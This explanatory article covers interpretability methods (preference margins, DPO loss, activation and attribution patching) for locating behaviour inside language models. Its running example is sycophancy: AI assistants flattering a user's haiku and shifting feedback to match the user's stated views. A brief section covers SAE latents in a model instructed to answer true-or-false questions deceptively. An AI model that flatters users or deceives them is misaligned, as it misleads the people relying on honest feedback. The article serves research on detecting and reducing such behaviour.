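# Using preference objectives to locate behavior inside neural networks

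## Preference pairs, network components and patching

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. AI developers collect many such pairs to train language models. Researchers can also use them to study which internal parts of an existing model push it towards each response.

In an example from *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a user pastes a haiku into a chat, writes "I love this haiku" and asks for a critique. One reply praises the poem and another lists its weaknesses. Suppose the critical reply is the preferred one. A model could produce either, but the user's enthusiasm tends to make praise more likely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave warmer feedback on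 the same text when the user claimed to like it and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. Researchers call this sycophancy. Something inside the model must produce this tendency, and the two replies can be used to look for it.

"Preferred" means only that whoever labeled the pair wanted that response. The researcher chooses for the haiku, but human annotators choose in public preference data, and they sometimes pick the flattering reply. When Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people had chosen. Newer measurements suggest the effect is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred response in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable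 one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries, and it was often largest where the user was right and the response should have agreed. Still, anyone who uses pairs from such a dataset to look for the source of honest criticism will sometimes have the flattering response labeled as preferred.

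### From two replies to one number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(response | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

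To score a fixed reply, a researcher runs the prompt and reply through the model together and looks up the probability of the reply's next token at each position. This method, called teacher forcing, generates no new text and gives every term of the sum in one pass.

The preference margin is the difference between two such sums:

m = log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(dispreferred | prompt)

Suppose the critical reply has a log-probability of −62 and the flattering reply −57. The margin is then −5, and the model is about 148 times as likely to produce that exact flattering reply as that exact critical one. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian et al., 2026) uses the same margin for pairs of short factual answers.

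Working with a difference removes much that is irrelevant. Both replies are in English and concern a haiku, so the parts of the model that handle English and haiku should contribute about equally to each and largely cancel. Nanda makes this argument in *Attribution Patching* for a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives the bag to someone. Subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" isolates the choice between the names from whatever leads the model to predict a name.

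A margin can also shift a lot without any visible change in behavior. If an intervention raises it from −5 to −2, the model still favors the flattering reply, and the text it would generate on its own may resemble neither reply in the pair.

The margin also sits at the center of direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For one pair, with y⁺ the preferred and y⁻ the dispreferred response to prompt x, the loss is

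L = −log σ( β log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this over all pairs. Collecting the terms gives a shorter form:

L = −log σ( β (m − m_ref) )

Here m_ref is the margin under the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model before DPO began. The loss therefore falls as the model's margin rises relative to m_ref. A model whose margin has risen from −5 to −2 has lowered its loss, even though it still gives the flattering reply the higher probability.

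The parameter β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. In the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO, β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the DPO loss, a higher β makes the incentive to move run out sooner. Every pair starts at a loss of about 0.69. Widening the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses by three units lowers the loss to 0.55 if β is 0.1, but to 0.05 if β is 1, which leaves little to gain by moving further.

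### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, stress how much depends on this addition. Since the final vector is a sum of what earlier parts put in, it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, so the accounting is not quite this clean.)

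Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then adds a transformed copy of the information at those positions, scaled by the weights. A head could carry the word "love" from the user's message to the position where the reply begins.

The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

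MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each neuron has a fixed vector v and an activation m, a number that depends on the input and is unrelated to the margin. The neuron adds v, scaled by m, to the stream.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE latent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real ones, where 1 would mean an identical direction. A score for the latents cannot reflect anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

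"Component" covers all of these, along with groups of weights. The basic tool for scoring components with little compute is the gradient. Training uses gradients with respect to weights, but the same backward pass also yields gradients with respect to activations, with the weights and the prompt held fixed. If the gradient of the margin with respect to a neuron's activation is 0.4, then raising that activation by 0.1 raises the margin by roughly 0.04. This holds only for small changes, because the network is not linear. A large gradient also does not show that the activation ever changes in practice. If a neuron has the same activation whether the user loves or hates the poem, it cannot explain why the two prompts get different replies, however sensitive the margin is to it.

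### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a component and measures what happens. It needs a second prompt that differs from the first in the one respect of interest. For the haiku, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replace "I love this haiku" with "I hate this haiku". There are then three runs:

1. In the original run, the model processes the "love" prompt, and the researcher records the margin between the critical and the flattering reply.
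2. In the contrasting run, the model processes the "hate" prompt, and the researcher stores the output of the attention head under study.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the "love" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites that head's output with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes, and the researcher records the new margin.

The indirect effect of the head is the change in the score:

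indirect effect = m(patched) − m(original)

The name comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics. Changing "love" to "hate" affects the reply along many routes, and the patch isolates the route through one component. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues omit the subtraction from their printed formula, leaving only the patched margin. This shifts every head's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but a head with no effect no longer scores zero.

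Some researchers rescale the effect so that it can be compared across models and prompts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the full difference between the two unpatched runs. A value of 0 then means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the patch alone reproduced the effect of changing the whole prompt.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. The "love" and "hate" prompts both contain a haiku, so the parts that recognize a haiku behave alike in both runs and patching doesn't identify them, however necessary they are. The source of the critical reply matters too. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take it from the model's own answer to the "hate" prompt, so a sycophantic model is following the user in both replies. A head could score highly on this pair because it tracks the user's opinion or just because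 it favors harsh words over kind ones.

Patching takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own patched run. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes for one pair of 100-token prompts. Patching its roughly 307,000 MLP neurons the same way takes about 31 million. Nanda estimates that attribution patching, which replaces the patched runs with a gradient-based approximation, is about 30,000 times faster for the heads.

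Patching and contrastive scores developed side by side. Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, and in 2021 Jacovi and colleagues explained the decisions of text classifiers by contrasting two candidate classes. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this contrast to next-token prediction. They asked why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" instead of "crying". They took the gradient of the difference between the two scores with respect to each input token and found that "dog" favored "barking". Also in 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for stored facts using a form of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored internal vectors from a clean run to see which ones brought the right answer back. All of this work compared single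 tokens or class labels, but a flattering tone spreads over a whole reply, so no single token can represent it. In July 2025, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues presented a workshop version of a method that uses contrasting pairs of longer texts, in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*.

### Carrying, causing and controlling

When researchers say they have "located" a behavior in a component, they may mean that the component carries information about the behavior, that it helps cause the behavior, or that changing it is a good way to control the behavior. Often only some of these are true of a given component, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

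The usual test of whether a component carries information about a property is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict that property from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in an image model trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes could recover the count from the positions of the objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but patching the same positions flipped the model's answer.

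Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap in a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE latents in two ways, by alignment with a truth probe and by the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high by both measures flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The latents ranked high by both measures therefore help cause the answer, but they don't offer a good way to control honesty. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

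A component can have a large causal effect on a behavior because it does something more general. Chen and colleagues patched attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on science questions that the model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. Heads in two separate ranges of layers had large effects. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers ran a control with no user opinion, in which the right answer moved to a different letter. The late heads mattered there too, which suggests that they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. The early heads mattered only when the user had voiced an opinion. Disabling a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. Ranking the heads by indirect effect in the sycophancy experiment alone would have mixed the two groups.

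Control usually means steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The standard method, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector to the activations at certain layers during generation. The vector is often the average activation on examples that show the behavior minus the average on examples that do not. Sometimes the parts that carry a behavior are also good places to steer it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probes detected sycophancy most clearly in a few middle-layer heads, and steering those heads reduced it most.

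Causal evidence for a location does not guarantee that editing or steering there will work well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts in GPT-J and then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Steering differs from rewriting a fact in the weights, so this result may not fully carry over, but Jing and colleagues report a similar one for steering. Measurements taken without intervening, such as how well a direction separates right answers from wrong ones, added little to predictions of whether steering along it would work. The change in the margin after adding a small amount of the vector predicted the effect of larger amounts much better.

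## Which preference score to differentiate

A gradient has to be computed from a single number. Researchers can use the preference margin or several other scores, and the choice can change which components rank highest. The main candidates are listed below, with every probability conditional on the prompt. The preferred response y⁺ has n⁺ tokens, and the dispreferred response y⁻ has n⁻.

| Score | Value for one pair |
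|---|---|
| Single-token logit difference | logit(token from y⁺) − logit(token from y⁻), at one position |
| Whole-response margin | m = log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) |
| Length-normalized margin | log p(y⁺) / n⁺ − log p(y⁻) / n⁻ |
| DPO loss | −log σ( β (m − m_ref) ) |
| Reward model difference | r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) |

The r in the last row is the rating from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict which responses people prefer.

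All five compare two responses. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead uses one, measuring how much each prompt token supports a fixed answer. Part of the evidence for comparing two comes from a test by Yin and Neubig. They used sentences in which grammar determines which word is the evidence for the prediction. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". In both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, scores for the difference between the correct and incorrect words generally ranked the right evidence higher than scores for the correct word alone, which did not always do better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

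One response can still be enough for some purposes. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole-response margin to find the input tokens that most favor each response, then builds steering vectors from those tokens. The paper reports that the method remains effective with a single reference response.

### What cancels in the margin

Suppose the critical reply to the haiku begins "Your haiku is vague" and the flattering one begins "Your haiku is lovely", with each word a single token. Under teacher forcing, the same text precedes each of the first three words in both replies, so the model gives those words the same probabilities. Their terms in the margin cancel, so a component that affects only these three predictions has a gradient of zero.

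The fourth word differs, but the text before it is still the same. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of a normalizer Z, the sum of the exponentials of all the logits in the vocabulary:

log p(vague) = logit(vague) − log Z

log p(lovely) = logit(lovely) − log Z

As Jafari, Xue and Salim show in *MetaSteer* (2026), Z depends on the text so far and not on which token the researcher looks up, so subtraction removes it:

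log p(vague) − log p(lovely) = logit(vague) − logit(lovely)

If the logits of "vague" and "lovely" are 7 and 9, the difference is −2. If a component then raises the logit of "charming" from 8 to 10, "vague" and "lovely" both become less likely, but the difference stays at −2.

The logit difference is the single-token score in the table. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most, mainly because it is almost linear in the residual stream. A head's contribution to the difference is therefore about the same whatever the other components are doing. By comparison, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

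From the fifth word on, the contexts differ. Both replies might continue with "and the last line", but those words follow "vague" in one reply and "lovely" in the other. The hidden states and normalizers therefore differ, and the terms no longer cancel exactly. If the model gives "and" a slightly higher probability after "lovely", the components responsible for that difference affect the margin, even though they may have nothing to do with sycophancy. In a 200-token reply, nearly all the terms come after the contexts diverge. Some of them do reflect sycophancy, since a critic names the poem's weaknesses in the later sentences, but the margin adds them to the unrelated terms.

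### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

The choice between logits and log-probabilities matters a good deal when there is no second response. Nguyen (2026) measured its effect in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, using 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open. The model OLMoE-1B-7B wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. For each generated token, Nguyen calculated the contribution of every input token with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline (here, embeddings of all zeros) to the actual input. Nguyen kept the model, prompts and generated tokens fixed and changed only the score being differentiated, which was the generated token's logit, log-probability or probability.

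The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens were quite different. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and the top-5 overlap is the share of the top five tokens that two rankings have in common. The last column follows from the algebra for two tokens at the same position, not from the experiment.

| Scores for one fixed token | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | Does contrasting two tokens remove the disagreement? |
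|---|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 | Yes, completely |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 | No |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 | No |

A logit and a log-probability differ by log Z. The gradient of log Z is the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so a ranking based on log-probability also reflects the other tokens to which the model gives substantial probability. Taking the difference between two tokens' scores cancels log Z at every point along the path, so the logit and log-probability rankings become identical.

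Probabilities are a different matter. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. At any single point this only rescales the gradient, which cannot change a ranking. But integrated gradients combines many points, and p changes along the way, so the probability score gives extra weight to the points where p is high. Contrasting two probabilities makes things worse, because the difference then has two terms with unequal weights:

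∇(p⁺ − p⁻) = p⁺ ∇log p⁺ − p⁻ ∇log p⁻

The haiku replies have log-probabilities of −62 and −57, so the gradient for the flattering reply would get about 148 times the weight of the other, and the score would in effect explain only the flattering reply.

The exact correlations deserve some caution. Integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the score, but on this model they were often far off. On 60 of the questions, the median error was 121% of the change with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. Nguyen traced most of the error to the model's design, which sends each token through a few of many "expert" blocks and can switch experts partway along the path. Some of the disagreement between scores could therefore be numerical error. The rankings did contain information, since deleting tokens in the ranked order worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the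 generated tokens. Also, the experiment ranked prompt tokens, and rankings of heads or neurons might agree more or less closely.

Patching results also depend on which score is used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and measured how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. This measure was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference, so a researcher using probability would have considered that position much more important.

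*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, points out that probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales and show how likely a token is relative to the whole vocabulary. But if a component lowers the logit of an already unlikely answer, the probability may barely change because it was already near zero.

### One token or the whole response

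The single-token score fits behavior that one token determines, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question. Researchers often apply it to longer answers by scoring only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names that span several tokens. This works when the first token identifies the answer. It could not separate "United States" from "United Kingdom", which share a first token. Two critiques of a haiku may start with "Your" and "This", a difference that may have little to do with the behavior being studied.

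Suitable token pairs are also hard to find in ordinary model output. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in failures on four benchmarks, mostly by a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. For each failure, they tried to identify the first wrong token and an alternative that put the model back on a correct path when substituted. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the model wrote one where "and" would have been fine. They found a clean pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics but for only 17% to 21% on the other benchmarks. Their criteria were strict, so looser ones would have found more. For the pairs they found, masking about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough on average to reverse the model's choice. They suggest comparing phrases or reasoning steps instead, because many failures build up over several tokens.

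The whole-response margin avoids the search for a decisive token, but it lets the reply's own words count as causes. Once "lovely" is in the text, it makes more praise likely. A head that carries "lovely" forward can then score highly at every later word of praise, even though other components set the tone. Nguyen found something similar for input tokens. When the earlier words of an answer could receive credit for the later ones, they received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the question. Excluding them also reordered the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.63 between the old and new rankings. A contrast does not fix this, because the two replies have different earlier words.

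A compromise is to keep the whole response but weight its tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompt the model to judge which of two responses is better and weight each token by how much attention the model gives it while judging. Training with these weights outperformed standard DPO, and the same weights could be used in a margin for locating components. They may not be ideal for tone, because in the training data for one of the two models, the highest weights went mostly to words like "True", "No" and "Neutral", which matter most in classification answers.

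### Unequal lengths

Responses in a pair rarely have the same number of tokens. In the public preference data that Huang and colleagues used for one of their models, preferred responses averaged 269 tokens and dispreferred ones 235. For their other model, which generated its own responses, the averages were 357 and 366.

Each extra token adds a term to the gradient of the margin. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation adds 0.01 to the log-probability of every token in any text. If the preferred response has 269 tokens and the dispreferred one has 235, their log-probabilities rise by 2.69 and 2.35, so the margin rises by 0.34. The neuron appears to favor the preferred behavior, although it only makes text in general more predictable. Dividing each response's log-probability by its token count fixes this case, because both averages rise by 0.01 and the difference between them doesn't change.

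Normalizing also has drawbacks, because it can reverse the sign of the margin. If the critical reply has a log-probability of −62 over 40 tokens and the flattering reply has −57 over 30, the averages per token are −1.55 and −1.90. The model then favors the flattering reply by the ordinary margin (−5) but the critical reply by the normalized margin (+0.35). The sign of an individual component's contribution can change too. A neuron that adds 2.0 to the log-probability of the critical reply and 1.8 to that of the flattering reply raises the ordinary margin by 0.2 but lowers the normalized margin by 0.01.

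Normalizing by length also undoes the exact cancellations. The shared opening "Your haiku is" now has a weight of 1/40 in one reply and 1/30 in the other, so part of it stays in the score. Part of the normalizer Z at the first differing word stays for the same reason. Dropping the shared words before taking the averages removes the opening from the score, but still leaves part of Z.

Some scores involve length without raising any of these issues. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) scales β according to length but applies the same factor to the whole pair, which changes the gradient's size but not its direction, so the components keep their order. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) patches attention heads in vision-language models and measures the average log-probability per token of a fixed answer. Because there is only one answer, dividing by its length scales every head's effect on that example equally.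 Length normalization changes the ranking on a single pair only when the two responses have different lengths and each is divided by its own.

### The DPO loss

Write h for m − m_ref, so that the loss for one pair is L = −log σ(βh). Let a be any activation in the model under study. By the chain rule,

∇ₐL = (dL/dh) ∇ₐh

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so dL/dh = −β σ(−βh). Changing a has no effect on m_ref, so ∇ₐh = ∇ₐm. Putting these together gives

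∇ₐL = −β σ(−βh) ∇ₐm

Everything in front of ∇ₐm is one negative number that is the same for every component. For a single pair, the DPO loss therefore ranks components exactly as the margin does, with the sign reversed because a lower loss goes with a higher margin. The choice of β and of reference model makes no difference. (Jafari and colleagues also use this gradient, at a single token, in describing DPO as approximately one steering direction.)

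For one pair, the margin and the loss rank patches in the same order, because the loss always falls as the margin rises. The two rankings can differ if the researcher sorts by the absolute size of the effect. With β = 0.1 and h = 0, a patch that raises the margin by 12 lowers the loss by 0.43, while a patch that lowers the margin by 10 raises the loss by 0.62. The second patch therefore has a larger effect on the loss despite its smaller effect on the margin.

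Averaging over several pairs brings in real differences, because σ(−βh) varies from pair to pair. Take β = 0.1 and two pairs:

- On the first pair h = +20, meaning that the model favors the preferred response by 20 more than the reference does. The sigmoid weight is σ(−2) = 0.119.
- On the second pair h = −20, and the weight is σ(2) = 0.881, about 7.4 times as large.

Suppose neuron A has a margin gradient of 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second, while neuron B has 0 and 0.5. Averaging the margin gradients gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so A ranks first. With the DPO weights, the averages (omitting the common factor β) are 0.06 for A and 0.22 for B, so B ranks first.

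The weight of a pair depends only on how the model's margin compares with the reference margin, so the heavily weighted pairs aren't necessarily the ones where the model behaves badly. A pair with a margin of −50 gets a low weight of 0.119 if the reference margin is −70, even though the model strongly favors the dispreferred response. A pair with a margin of +50 gets a high weight of 0.881 if the reference margin is +70.

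How much this matters depends on β. A pair with h = −20 gets e^(20β) times the weight of a pair with h = +20. At β = 0.005, the value Huang and colleagues used in training, this ratio is 1.1, so the DPO ranking should be close to the ranking by average margin. At β = 1, the ratio is nearly 500 million, and the ranking depends almost entirely on pairs with negative h.

If the model is its own reference, h is zero on every pair, every weight is 0.5, and the average DPO gradient is −β/2 times the average margin gradient. But the reference margin has to stay fixed during differentiation. If the code computes it from the same live activations, h is always zero and so is the gradient.

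A higher margin or a lower DPO loss may only mean that the dispreferred response became less likely, not that the preferred one became more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can have this effect, because it lowers the probability of whichever answer the model was most confident in. In the haiku example, that answer is the flattering reply, so general damage could look like reduced sycophancy.

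The same thing happens in training. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, followed a small Qwen model through DPO. The probability of the preferred response rose slowly and then fell, while that of the dispreferred response fell throughout. Recording the two log-probabilities separately would show that both had fallen, but finding where the probability went requires looking at other responses as well. In another run, on the question "11 × 12 = ?", training raised the probability of the selected correct responses and lowered that of the selected incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of a response from neither group, which had been the model's most likely response at the start.

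### Reward models

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ). Anything that raises both ratings equally for a given prompt therefore cancels. DPO starts from the same formula but uses the language model in place of a reward model. Huang and colleagues give the implied rating as β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so the difference between their implied ratings is βh. For a single pair, this difference therefore ranks components in the same order as the margin does.

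A separate reward model is a different network, so when both responses are fixed text, the gradient of its score runs only through its own layers and does not reach the model that writes the responses. The gradient can show which parts of the reward model raise its rating of flattery, which is useful if developers plan to train with that rating, but not where another model's flattery comes from.

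Reward models can influence a margin analysis indirectly, through the labels. In one of the datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the preferred response is the one of five that a reward model called PairRM rated highest, and the dispreferred response is the one it rated lowest. Components that score highly on these pairs therefore favor the kind of response that PairRM rates highly.

### Choosing a score

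Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, since each takes little computation once the model has run. Two scores may produce different lists of components even if the underlying mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeatedly searched five small models for the connections behind a simple copying task. The searches returned different sets of connections, even when repeated under the same conditions, yet the sets were largely interchangeable in use. The researchers varied the input words, not the score, but the same caution seems reasonable when comparing scores.

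The logit difference is the natural choice for behavior that comes down to one token, because it is nearly linear and the normalizer cancels exactly. The whole-response margin is a better starting point for tone, honesty over several sentences, or anything else that no single token represents. Ideally, the researcher splits its terms by position to see whether a component matters at the critical words or only at punctuation such as commas. The length-normalized margin is a good check on the ordinary one. If a component ranks highly on the ordinary margin but drops sharply after normalization, length may be inflating its score.

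The DPO loss is worth using when the researcher has a meaningful reference, such as the same model before training, and wants to focus on pairs where the trained model has improved least or gotten worse. Without such a reference, the margin gives the same ranking with less work. A reward model's score difference is suited to studying the reward model itself.

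## Estimating a component's effect from one gradient

Whichever score a researcher chooses, attribution patching can estimate every component's effect from one gradient calculation, without the separate runs that exact patching needs.

Take one component and hold everything else about the input fixed. Let a be its activation in the original run ("I love this haiku"), a′ its activation in the contrasting run ("I hate this haiku"), and δ = a′ − a. Write M(a) for the score, such as the preference margin, as a function of this one activation. The exact indirect effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion turns M(a + δ) into a series of terms in δ, and attribution patching keeps only the first:

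M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

Subtracting M(a) from both sides gives the estimate:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

For a single neuron, the estimated effect is the gradient of the margin times the change in activation. If the gradient is 0.4 and the activation rises from 1.2 to 1.7 when "love" becomes "hate", the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The output of an attention head is a vector, so the researcher multiplies the gradient and the change in output entry by entry and adds up the results. If the activation is the same on both prompts, the estimate is zero.

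Three passes supply all the numbers. A forward pass on the contrasting prompt gives every a′, a forward pass on the original prompt gives every a and the score, and a backward pass from the score gives every gradient. A margin between two whole responses takes a little more computation, because the model has to process the original prompt once with each response. Either way, the number of passes does not grow with the number of components. By contrast, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that exact patching of every neuron at every position in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

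### Where a straight line fails

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, at the rate given by the gradient at the original activation. Two one-variable examples show how this assumption can make the estimate wrong.

Suppose M(a) = sigmoid(a) and patching changes a from 8 to 0. At 8 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.000335, so the estimate is 0.000335 × (−8), or about −0.003. The true effect is sigmoid(0) − sigmoid(8), or about −0.50. The estimate misses more than 99% of the effect, and a researcher who used it to choose components would discard this one.

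When patching in the other direction, from 0 to 8, the estimate is too large. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 2.0, four times the true effect of 0.50. The same two activations can therefore give an estimate that is far too small or far too large, depending on which prompt is treated as the original.

Now let M(a) = a² + 0.5a, and patch a from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5, but the true effect is 1.5. The estimate is too small because the curve gets steeper between 0 and 1, even though the curve is never flat there and the estimate has the right sign.

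### Early comparisons with exact patching

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component. They used a small model that completes Python docstrings, so they could also run exact patching for comparison. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They took the slope as a sign that the estimates were about twice the true effects. But scatter also flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52.

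Individual edges provide better evidence of overestimation. When the researchers gradually moved an outlying edge's activation from its original value to the contrasting one, the score changed quickly at first and then leveled off, as the sigmoid does between 0 and 8.

Despite the weak fit, the estimates were good at identifying the right edges. On two of three tasks, they were better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching, at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had found by hand. Running ACDC on only the edges with high estimates improved the results further on the docstring task, so Syed and colleagues recommend computing the estimates first and then running ACDC.

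The estimate cannot work when the score is KL divergence, a problem the preference margin doesn't have. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the original run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero.

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that the estimate misses, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They worried less about overestimates, since exact patching of the top candidates will expose those, but a component whose estimate is too low never gets that check. They found two common causes of underestimates.

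Saturation can make the gradient estimate wrong. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid, as in the first toy example. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to "love", the gradient for that key is close to zero, even if replacing the key would send the attention elsewhere. Recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and using the gradient only from the weights onward, fixes this. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

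The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −9.9, an error of only 10%, the total estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −9.9 leaves an estimate of 10, which raises the average. But when the score is a preference margin, taking absolute values removes the information about which response the component favors.

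Cancellation tended to depend on the prompt pair, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs. For these averages, they recommend the plain estimate for neurons and the query-key repair for attention. They tested only how well the estimates rank components, so their results don't show how close the estimates are to the true effect sizes.

### How large the error is

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the size of the error by keeping the next term of the Taylor expansion:

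exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the entries of the activation. δᵀHδ measures how sharply the score curves in the direction of the patch. Φ contains everything beyond second order. If L₃ is a limit on how fast H changes along the patch, then |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, so Φ shrinks quickly as the patch gets smaller. In the second toy example, H is 2 and δ is 1, so the second-order term ½δᵀHδ is 1, which is the amount the estimate missed.

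Dividing the second-order term by the estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high R means an unreliable estimate. R is more useful for detecting a large error than for measuring its size. In the second toy example, R is 2 / (2 × 0.5) = 2, and the error is twice the estimate. In the sigmoid example, R is about 4, which is high enough to clearly signal a problem, but the error is about 185 times the estimate because most of the error is in Φ.

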